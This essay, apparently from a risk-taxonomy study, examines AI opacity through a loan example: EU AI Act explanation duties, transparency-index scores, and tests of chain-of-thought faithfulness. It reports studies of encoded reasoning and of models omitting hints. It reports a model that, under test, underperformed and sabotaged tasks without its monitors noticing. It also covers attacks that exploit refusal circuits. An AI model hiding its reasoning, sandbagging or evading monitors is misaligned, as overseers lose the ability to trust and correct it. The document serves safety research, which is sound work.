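Some would argue that opacity is a risk source rather than a harm. Under the definition of harm that Gipiškis and colleagues use, a network does not harm anyone merely by being hard to understand. MIT's own definition also suggests this, since it lists what the challenges "can lead to".

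The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice classifies lack of transparency as a source of systemic risk. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, and one chapter applies to the most advanced models. An appendix to that chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists 37 sources of systemic risk, including "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency". Signatories must consider it when identifying systemic risks. It is not among the four risks the code specifies, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

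The objection is correct for incomprehensible models and missing documents, but less convincing for unexplained decisions. For example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant outside the protected group who scores −3, and gives her no reasons. The refusal is right under the bank's rules. She would have got the loan with 6 thousand more income or 3.75 thousand less debt, but nobody tells her, and she wastes a year moving her savings between accounts. A strict reader can still call the missing explanation a source and the lost year the harm. But even if she wasted no time and simply never learned why she was refused, the bank would have wronged her if she had a claim to reasons, much as a court wrongs a guilty defendant whom it convicts without a hearing. Gipiškis and colleagues include rights-related harms in their example taxonomy, so they have a place for this. Whether it counts as a harm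 depends on whether the person has such a claim, which varies by country and kind of decision.

The other objection is that opacity can be harmful, but good testing makes up for it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. A diagnostic model that outperforms specialists in careful trials might be worth using on the same grounds, and a hospital that chose a simpler but worse model so that it could explain the results would harm patients.

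This seems right where the tests resemble the actual use and somebody eventually sees whether each output was correct. A patient's later history often shows whether the diagnosis was right. The bank, however, learns only whether the people it accepted repay their loans, not whether the people it refused would have done so. Members of the protected group who score from 0 to just under 10 on income and debt might have repaid as reliably as everyone else, but the bank turned all of them away, so it has no repayment figures for them. Its model could still look excellent in every test based on the figures it has.

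The appeal to testing also assumes that outsiders can find out how good the tests were. A model may do well on a test because it saw the questions during training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with its test data. Anyone willing to accept an incomprehensible model because it passed its tests therefore has a stronger reason to object when companies withhold information.

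### Measuring what developers withhold

The index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency. For instance, a company can earn a point by listing its top five sources of licensed data. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. The indicators follow the supply chain of a foundation model, a large model on which others build applications. Upstream indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, others cover the model itself, and downstream indicators cover its distribution, use and effects.

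| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Reports by seven companies, the team's own search for six |

In 2025 IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The team also scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy.

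The fall from 58 to about 41 overstates the change in companies' behaviour, though it is hard to determine by how much. The team rewrote many indicators for 2025, adding new ones on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The team had also contributed to the rise in 2024 by asking companies to submit reports, in which the average company published new information on 16.6 indicators.

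Even so, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Among companies that the team scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost 6 or fewer. Of the six companies present in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much work a company puts into reporting.

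The index measures how much information companies withhold, not whether anyone understands the models. IBM scores highest, but it also warns in its atlas that explanations for the outputs of foundation models may be impossible to obtain. A company can disclose a lot about a model whose outputs nobody can explain. An applicant refused by a system built on such a model would not learn the reasons from IBM's score.

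### When a developer hides facts on purpose

Suppose the bank bought its formula from a supplier that knew it gave weight to group membership and left this out of the documentation to make the sale. Under the repository's causal taxonomy, the entity is Human and the intent is Intentional. Slattery and colleagues' code for intent requires an expected outcome, not malice, and the supplier expected the bank not to find out about the weight.

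The domain is harder to choose. Subdomain 7.4 fits best because the supplier made a decision process harder for the bank to understand, if one reads "challenges in understanding" to include challenges that somebody created. The fraud subdomain in domain 4 covers people who use AI systems to gain an advantage, but this supplier deceived the bank with a document. Subdomain 6.5, governance failure, concerns inadequate rules and oversight, and 3.1 concerns AI systems that inadvertently produce false information.

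The 41 records that PromptRiskDB lists under 7.4 contain no such case. None is coded Intentional, while 23 are coded Unintentional, 17 are coded Other and one has no intent code. The records come from 22 documents, with six records from IBM's atlas and three from Gipiškis and colleagues. One of these three has the same codes as the entry on chains of thought that contradict the answer. One of the other two may be the entry on encoded reasoning, whose code was unconfirmed, but at least one comes from another part of the catalogue.

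The codes reflect the sources' wording, so they don't measure how often developers hide information. Many sources describe opacity as a property of algorithms. TC260, for example, attributes it to complex internal workings, so its record has the codes AI and Unintentional. When a source mentions missing documentation without saying why it is missing, the rules assign the code "Other".

A few risks coded as caused by AI may result from human decisions. PromptRiskDB's record *Degree of Transparency and Explainability* reproduces a definition from *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* of transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a system reaches the relevant stakeholders. The people who build or run the system are normally responsible for passing on that information, yet the record lists the entity as AI and the intent as Unintentional. The coder may have been thinking of explainability,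 which the same passage defines separately as a property of the system, in which case the coding of the whole record reflects only half of its text.

Much of what the Transparency Index reports would count as intentional under the repository's own definition, because a company that decides not to publish its data sources expects the public not to know them. Not every such omission is wrongful. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) accepts that developers may leave security vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them. But a regulator who filters the 41 records for intentional risks gets an empty list, and could easily conclude that 7.4 is a problem for engineers alone. Recording incomprehensible models separately from withheld information would prevent this, because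 normally only withheld information involves somebody who could have decided otherwise.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use in Annex III. It treats the supplier's duty to a bank that uses such a system separately from the bank's duty to the credit applicant. Article 13 requires the supplier, which the Act calls the provider, to design a high-risk system so that the deployer, here the bank, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limits.

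Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by certain decisions demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that safety components of critical infrastructure are exempt and that the provider doesn't answer such requests itself. The deployer, such as a bank, must answer them, using what it learned from the Article 13 instructions.

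These duties now start at different times. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 13. That part will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 (confirmed by FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026) instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change Article 86, which still applies from 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*.

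On paper the applicant has therefore had a right to an explanation under Article 86 since August 2026, more than a year before the supplier must give the bank the information to write one. In practice she may have to wait longer. Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is mostly in the postponed part of the Act. And under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed part takes effect, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. That includes any high-risk system a bank uses today. Read literally, this leaves Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to before December 2027, and a bank that never redesigns its model could avoid it for much longer. A court might decide otherwise, since lawmakers did not change the date of Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August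 2030, but private banks have none.

Until then, the applicant depends mainly on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Its Article 22 covers decisions made solely by automated means, including her refusal, which was based on the formula alone. If a clerk had reviewed the score of −6 and made the final decision, she would be relying on Article 86 of the AI Act.

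## Written reasoning that does not match the answer

If the bank replaced its formula with a language model that writes a chain of thought before each decision, it could send that text to applicants as its reasons. A rejected applicant would learn why the bank refused her only if the text described what led to the refusal. The catalogue has two entries on text that fails to do this, one about reasoning that is inconsistent with the answer and one about encoded reasoning.

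### Unfaithful, encoded and unwritten reasoning

Readers can spot some unfaithful reasoning, as when the written reasoning describes the loan as affordable but the model then refuses it. The catalogue's entry describes only this visible kind. It is harder to see when the reasoning doesn't match the real cause of the decision. Suppose the model writes only that the applicant earns less than average and owes more, but would have accepted a non-member with the same income and debt. The text then omits her membership, which made the difference, and nobody could tell this from her file alone.

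In encoded reasoning, the text is readable but also contains the deciding fact in a hidden form that only the model can use. The choice between "complete" and "in order" recorded the applicant's group in this way. Ordinary unfaithful reasoning leaves her group out of the text entirely.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, treat encoded reasoning as a form of unfaithfulness because the argument people can read is not the one the model uses. It deserves its own entry because it needs a different remedy. A program that rewords the text can destroy a code, but it can't supply a reason the model never wrote down. The terms vary between papers. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, call disguised reasoning "steganographic" and use "encoded" for openly unreadable text.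 The catalogue follows Roger and Greenblatt in using "encoded" for disguised reasoning.

A model can also reach a decision through internal computation without writing any reasoning. All language models leave some of their computation unwritten, since choosing even a single word takes many internal steps. An applicant who receives only the word "refused" gets no explanation, so she isn't misled by one. This is ordinary opacity, which differs from unfaithful and encoded reasoning because both of those look like explanations.

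### Planting a hint

No short formula describes how a language model reaches its answer, so researchers cannot check the written reasoning against one. Instead, they introduce something that influences the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it.

Suppose an auditor gives the bank's model 1,000 applications, and it accepts 600. She runs the same applications again with one line added to each: "The branch manager thinks this applicant should be refused." The model now refuses 200 of the 600 it had accepted. She reads the reasoning in those 200 cases and finds that it mentions the manager in 50 of them and only factors such as income and debt in the other 150. The faithfulness rate is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%.

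The calculation leaves out the other 800 applications. The model had already refused 400 of them, so the hint had nothing to change, and it accepted the remaining 400 despite the hint. Even if the reasoning mentioned the manager in all 800, the rate would still be 25%.

Some of the 200 changes may have nothing to do with the manager, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The auditor can estimate how often this happens by running the original applications twice. If 20 of the 600 acceptances turn into refusals without any hint, about 20 of the 200 changes are probably due to chance. Reasoning that doesn't mention the manager in those cases has left nothing out. If the reasoning mentions him in none of those 20 cases, the corrected rate is 50 ÷ 180, or about 28%.

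The 28% rate applies only to the manager's opinion, and the model may mention other influences more or less often. To measure the rate for group membership, the auditor would have to change that entry in each file, find the decisions that change as a result, and count how many of their explanations mention the group.

### What the tests have found

The hint test goes back to work by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to the prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts an authority figure suggested an answer, and in others the positions of the correct answers in the worked examples followed a pattern. These features shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

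Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mention the planted cue significantly more often than models without this training, even after allowing for false positives. The paper hypothesizes that rewarding a model by fixed rules may encourage faithful reasoning.

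Reasoning models often fail to mention hints that influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models with six types of hint on multiple-choice questions from two standard tests of knowledge. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so a long explanation is not a sign of a faithful one. Chen and colleagues also studied the effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. Rewarding correct answers improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

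Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. He gave each model 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Three others planted an answer key in the question's metadata, described what the automated grader expected, or presented the answer as coming from a stolen answer key. The sixth moved the wrong answer to the top of the options. Young left it out of his main comparison because it adds no text for the reasoning to mention. The other five hints changed an answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases.

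Young had two automated classifiers decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. One was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. If it found none, three other language models voted on whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

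| Model | Faithfulness rate, Sonnet judge (%) | Faithfulness rate, pipeline (%) | Pipeline minus Sonnet (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | 7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | 9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | 30.6 |
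| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8 | 75.1 | 12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9 | 67.4 | 6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9 | 80.2 | 23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | 66.5 | 10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | −2.6 |
| All influenced cases | 69.7 | 82.6 | 12.9 |

Rates vary widely between models, and size does not explain the differences. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but their rates differ by almost 25 points when Sonnet is the judge. Young attributes such differences mainly to how developers train their models.

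### Why the rates disagree

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% of the time in Young's. Young offers three likely reasons for the difference, none of which has much to do with the model's tendency to disclose hints: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and his judge counted more kinds of statements as acknowledgment.

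Changing only the classifier can also change the rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the pipeline and seventh under the Sonnet judge. The hint about the professor has the highest acknowledgment rate of the five hints under the pipeline, 97.3%, and the second lowest under the Sonnet judge, 53.9%. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compares three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases and concludes that they measure different things under the same name. On hints of this type, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

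Suppose the loan model writes, "The manager wants a refusal, but I should judge for myself," then finds fault with the applicant's debt and refuses her. A keyword search counts this reasoning as faithful because it mentions the manager. A judge who asks what the refusal depended on may not, because the text denies the manager's influence. The sentence still shows an auditor that the manager's opinion was in the file, but it gives the applicant false reassurance. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless readers know what question the classifier had to answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* recommends publishing this question in full and using at least two classifiers.

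Young compared the classifiers with each other and not with human judgments, so it is also unclear which is closer to the truth. In addition, the pipeline's three voting models received at most 4,000 characters of each text, but half of OLMo-3-7B-Think's chains of thought ran to more than 3,818 tokens (words or parts of words), probably about 15,000 characters. The voting models may therefore not have received an acknowledgment near the end of such a text.

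How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Young's hints were all harmful because they led to a wrong answer, so his rates may be too high for the influences people most often meet in practice, where a shortcut happens to give the right answer.

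The figures so far concern the chain of thought, but many users see only the final answer. Using a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He suggests that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. The evidence does not establish this, because a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, if the bank sends the applicant only the final answer, she may remain uninformed even when the model reasons faithfully.

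### Whether models encode their reasoning

Roger and Greenblatt tested whether encoded reasoning was possible by training OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to carry an intermediate result in innocuous-looking text. The model had to infer a user's politics and then flatter the user by agreeing. It matched users' views more accurately than a model that answered directly. The advantage disappeared when the wording carried no information, so the hidden content must have caused it. Even with direct instruction, the model failed to learn the encoding properly in two of six training runs.

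Roger and Greenblatt also tested paraphrasing as a defence. They built the strongest hiding schemes they could, had a weaker model reword the text, and measured how much hidden information survived. Under the right conditions, the best scheme retained at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text on average, enough to distinguish eight possibilities in roughly 170 words of English. The paraphrasing model must be too weak to read the hidden message, because otherwise it might copy the message into the new text. It also must not make the answers noticeably worse. They propose rewording long chains of thought at several points, so that small amounts of surviving information can't add up.

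This limit matters more for long calculations than for the loan decision. A hidden plan with many steps would need far more than 3 bits, but one bit is enough to record whether an applicant belongs to the protected group. Paraphrasing would still remove a crude signal like "complete" versus "in order", but the measured limit doesn't guarantee that it removes every one-bit signal. Paraphrasing also does nothing about ordinary unfaithfulness, because a paraphrase of "she earns less than average and owes more" still leaves out her group.

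Rewording can also show whether a model is using a code, without anyone having to decipher it. If the model needs information carried by the exact wording, its performance should drop when someone changes that wording. Roger and Greenblatt cite experiments by Lanham and colleagues (2023) in which rewording made little difference on mathematics and logic problems, and they conclude that the models of that time were unlikely to be encoding their reasoning on such problems.

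Models have since come closer to being capable of steganographic reasoning, but Schulz and colleagues report in September 2026 that nobody has yet observed it in a production model. They also report that models learn to pass on a hidden message far more easily than to encode their reasoning. The catalogue's claim that encoded reasoning might emerge naturally therefore remains a forecast. Unfaithful reasoning, by contrast, appears in every model in Young's table.

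### The case for reading the chain of thought anyway

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's reasoning is worth reading even though it can omit what decided the answer. The paper, which has 41 authors, many of them from rival AI companies, recommends that developers use an automated monitor to read chains of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour, as one safeguard among several. Such a monitor needs the text to be monitorable, meaning that a reader can detect misbehaviour from it. A text can be monitorable without being fully faithful. For example, if the loan model's reasoning gives a muddled account of income and debt but includes the remark that members of this group are a bad risk, the auditor can still detect the discrimination.

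Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why models might reveal this much. One is habit. Models often write down what they are doing even when they don't have to, including phrases such as "Let's hack" when they exploit a flaw in their training. Training can change habits, so Korbak and colleagues don't regard this as a robust basis for safety.

The other reason is that models must write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which produce each token by passing information upward through a fixed number of layers. A result from an upper layer can return to the lower layers only if the model writes it down and reads it back as input. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers allow must therefore be partly written out. Because models learn from human writing, they tend to use this text much as people would. If serious sabotage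 requires long planning, at least part of the plan should appear in readable language.

On this view, the low rates in hint tests are less alarming than they look, because following a hint takes almost no reasoning and a model can do it without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues object that faithfulness tests mostly use simple questions and don't separate what a model must write from what it tends to write. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help the loan applicant. Weighing three numbers is also an easy task, so a model can discriminate without writing anything that reveals it. The argument from necessity applies to elaborate schemes but not to quick, prejudiced decisions.

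Korbak and colleagues also expect monitorability to be fragile. Heavy training on results alone may cause the chain of thought to drift away from ordinary language. If developers reward chains of thought for looking harmless, models may learn to write harmless-looking text without changing their behavior. Training the final answers can have a weaker version of the same effect, since the same network writes both. New architectures could let models do more of their reasoning internally. For similar reasons, the paper makes no recommendation on whether companies should show users the chain of thought. Showing it lets outsiders report problems but also gives a company a commercial motive to make the text look good.

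The industry has since accepted much of this argument. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that technical and commercial pressures could end developers' ability to monitor chains of thought, and calls for standards to measure it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score each text for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These scores are easy to obtain and would expose gibberish and missing steps. But a smooth rationalisation could score well on both. For example, the statement that an applicant earns less and owes more is legible and seems sufficient for a refusal.

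### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is an example of the decline that Korbak and colleagues feared. OpenAI describes it as the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without OpenAI's internal monitors detecting them.

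OpenAI points out that these findings rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and that in other tests Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol. This is a reason not to infer that Astra hides things of its own accord. But monitorability also decreased in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to a system card passage reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong commentary. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

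A model that writes less about its misbehaviour also makes other measurements harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model reasons about how graders will score it. A few days after publication, OpenAI revised that section to stress that the count includes only what the model writes down. If the count falls from one model to the next, the newer model may be thinking about its graders less, or just mentioning them less.

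OpenAI has seen no evidence of disguised reasoning in Astra. It takes this as a sign that the danger of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which is the argument from necessity again. Another LessWrong commentary, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, calls the card's claims about the model's inability to use steganography unjustified. OpenAI's inference fails if a model can disguise long reasoning, and failing to find a code is weaker evidence than demonstrating that the model can't use one.

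The inference also depends on how much a model can work out before it writes. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more internal steps for each token. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until none of a model's reasoning was visible. They were not necessarily worried that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

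### Choosing a subdomain

PromptRiskDB codes inconsistent reasoning as 7.4, which fits the catalogue's description of such reasoning as something that "does not give sufficient transparency". Unfaithful reasoning in the wider sense is harder to classify because it can also involve false information (3.1) or an AI system that pursues its own goals against human wishes (7.1).

Written reasoning can fail to match the answer without being false. The model that mentions only the applicant's income and debt makes no false statement, so the case fits 7.4 and not 3.1. If the model adds, "Her debt was the only reason," that statement is false, and she may act on it. A coder can then choose the category by what the false statement is about. A wrong figure for her debt is false information about the world and belongs in 3.1, even if the model accurately reports that it used that figure. A false account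 of why the model refused her is a failure to explain a decision, so the narrower category, 7.4, is the better choice.

To code an omission as 7.1, the coder needs evidence that the model has a goal that conflicts with the bank's instructions and that the omission serves this goal. Suppose tests showed that the model steers applicants towards expensive loans against the bank's orders, and that it leaves the price out of its reasoning only when it has information that someone is monitoring it. That would justify 7.1 and change the intent code from Unintentional to Intentional. A hint test shows that a cause is missing from the text but not why, so it can't provide this evidence, and none of the percentages in Young's table is a rate of deception.

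The results for Astra fall under more than one category. When testers tell a model to evade monitoring and it succeeds, the conflicting goal comes from the testers, and the test demonstrates an ability. That fits 7.2, dangerous capabilities, better than 7.1. The decline in the standard tests, where nobody asked for concealment, fits 7.4. Encoded reasoning belongs in 7.4 if a model develops it only because it improves performance, and in 7.1 if the model uses it to conceal sabotage.

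Reasoning that is never written out also belongs in 7.4, but unlike the chain-of-thought record, it raises the question of whether the loss of transparency was intentional. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to weigh monitorability before they adopt a new architecture, and to document the decision if they go ahead without it. If a developer knowingly gives up readable reasoning to make its model more efficient, the loss of transparency is an expected result of a human decision, so the causal codes should be Human and Intentional.

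## Harmful use of interpretability research

The catalogue's entry on misuse covers cases in which somebody uses their understanding of a model to do harm. The researchers who supplied that understanding were often trying to make models safer.

### What counts as dual use

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora et al., 2023) defines dual use as the malicious reuse of research artefacts, such as code, data and models, that their makers developed without harmful intent. The definition is for natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It is narrower than the common meaning of the term, which covers any method that could serve both good and bad ends. It excludes unintended harm, such as the gender stereotypes that a translation system picks up from its training data, and work whose main purpose is harmful.

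Suppose the bank has replaced its formula with a neural network, and a published method locates the component that tracks group membership. The compliance officer can use the method to remove that component's influence, but an employee who wants to keep members of the group from borrowing can use it to strengthen that influence. The employee's use of the method is dual use. If the officer strengthens the influence by mistake, applicants suffer the same harm, but the mistake doesn't count as dual use under this definition.

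Censorship is a borderline case of harmful use. Kaffee and colleagues distinguish violence from sanction, which is harm that the people in power consider justified, and their definition focuses on violence. A government that alters a model to withhold news of a protest would probably call this law enforcement, and therefore a sanction. Gipiškis and colleagues list censorship of information as a possible misuse without specifying who does it or why. Their wording works better for recording harms, because the person who asks about the protest is denied the news whether or not the government considers that justified.

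### Attacks, edits and acceleration

Researchers have shown that altering a language model's internals can remove much of its safety behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, says an attacker may not have to alter the model. If researchers publish the circuit (a group of connected components) that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, an attacker with access to the model can look for requests that don't activate the circuit. Similarly, if a developer monitors internal features that signal danger, an attacker who knows which features these are can try to avoid activating them.

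Editing methods change a particular fact in a model's weights while trying to leave the rest unchanged. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of changing a model's stored location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. A provider can use these methods to correct an outdated fact, but someone with the same access to a bank's chatbot could make it tell refused applicants that they have no right to an explanation. Early methods often damaged the rest of the model, which might have alerted its owner. Barez and colleagues report that newer methods have largely reduced such side effects, and they warn that greater precision also makes malicious edits harder to detect. They therefore stress controlling who can change a deployed model and being able to audit it.

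Interpretability research could also lead to harm by accelerating AI development, even without an attacker. If researchers discover how a model performs a task, a developer may use the discovery to build a more capable model, and AI could become more powerful before anyone knows how to control it. The definition of dual use in *Thorny Roses* excludes this concern because the developer means no harm. In the terms that Gipiškis and colleagues use, the extra capability is at most a risk source rather than a harm in itself. The harm depends on what people do with the more capable model and how far safety research has progressed by then.

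### How three lists divide the risks

Shi and colleagues list four risks of interpretability: dual use, adversarial attacks, misunderstanding or over-trust, and the acceleration of uncontrollable risks. Barez and colleagues also list four, but only for mechanistic interpretability. Epistemic risk is false confidence after an incomplete or wrong analysis. Operational risk is a tool failing in deployment, often without warning. Adversarial risk covers attacks and malicious edits, and opportunity cost is the money and effort that interpretability takes from other safety work.

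| Concern | Gipiškis and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that use knowledge of internals | Misuse | Adversarial attacks, dual use | Adversarial risk |
| Harmful edits | Misuse | Dual use | Adversarial risk |
| Too much trust in an analysis | Misunderstanding or overestimating | Misunderstanding or over-trust | Epistemic risk |
| Tools that fail in deployment | No separate entry | No separate entry | Operational risk |
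| Faster growth of capabilities | No entry | Acceleration | No entry |
| Neglect of other safety work | No entry | No entry | Opportunity cost |

The first two categories in the list by Shi and colleagues overlap, since their paragraph on dual use also mentions stronger adversarial attacks. Their examples of acceleration, scaling laws and chain of thought, are weak evidence that interpretability research speeds up AI. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training data, and researchers can measure performance without examining a model's internals. They can also ask a model to reason step by step without knowing how it works inside. The examples show only that research insights in general can speed up AI.

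The catalogue has no entry under interpretability for acceleration, perhaps because it is meant to help providers and standards bodies manage the risks of particular models. A provider can test whether its safeguards withstand an attack, but no test of its model would show that a paper had sped up the whole industry. The omission is sensible for a provider's checklist, but acceleration matters to a public body that decides which research to fund.

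Barez and colleagues also suggest in their survey that sufficiently capable models, if exposed to published methods, may learn to represent information in ways that resist analysis. This effect of publication would involve neither an attacker nor a developer. Barez and colleagues compare the possible result to an arms race, in which better tools for inspecting models lead models to become harder to inspect. They present this as a possibility and report no case of it.

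### Whether researchers should withhold findings

The argument for restricting publication of a finding has three premises: the finding helps attackers, they would otherwise lack it, and defenders gain less from it than attackers do. If all three are true, publishing the finding leaves people less safe.

Some findings help attackers much more than others. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which concerns tests of how easily people can get around a model's safeguards, distinguishes releases that merely document a weakness from those that materially reduce the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs. For example, a paper reporting that refusal in a small model depends on a few components documents a weakness, whereas software that finds such components in any model reduces the effort needed for an attack.

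Attackers also need access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but attackers generally don't have this access to models that run only on a company's servers. This protection is incomplete because attacks developed on an open model sometimes work on a closed one, as Gipiškis and colleagues note. Expertise is another barrier for now. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, states that only very expert people can use interpretability to look for a system's weak points, and that current studies sometimes cover only toy examples. It also raises the question of whether specialists in other fields could learn to use such tools on their own systems. If the tools became that easy to learn, more attackers could use them too.

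The second premise is doubtful wherever attackers have easier methods. Many jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, require no knowledge of its internals. Barez and colleagues report that careful wording of the prompt is often a better way to control a model's behaviour in general than intervening inside the model. In the main example of an adversarial attack in *Large Language Model Safety*, researchers used interpretability tools to track damage that had been caused by other means. An attacker could have caused the same damage without the tools.

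*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a paper from another field, studies how people manipulate the sources that AI search engines cite. It justifies its own publication by arguing that companies already sell this service, that defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do, and that withholding them would prevent anyone from judging how serious the problem is. The team still withholds the templates and tools that would make manipulation easier. The first argument relies on evidence of an existing market. To make a similar argument, interpretability researchers who had just discovered a circuit would have to show that attackers already knew about it.

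The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that research meant for defence can shift the balance between attackers and defenders in unpredictable ways, and cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity. Barez and colleagues are more optimistic about interpretability, their own field. They argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both sides, and that openness lets other researchers check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They believe dual use calls for responsible deployment and evaluation but doesn't justify restricting interpretability research.

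The same survey advises researchers not to publish detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour when the potential harm is too great, and to let developers fix flaws first. These positions are compatible if one distinguishes the field as a whole from individual findings. For example, a security researcher can support open research and still wait a month before describing a vulnerability in a bank's website.

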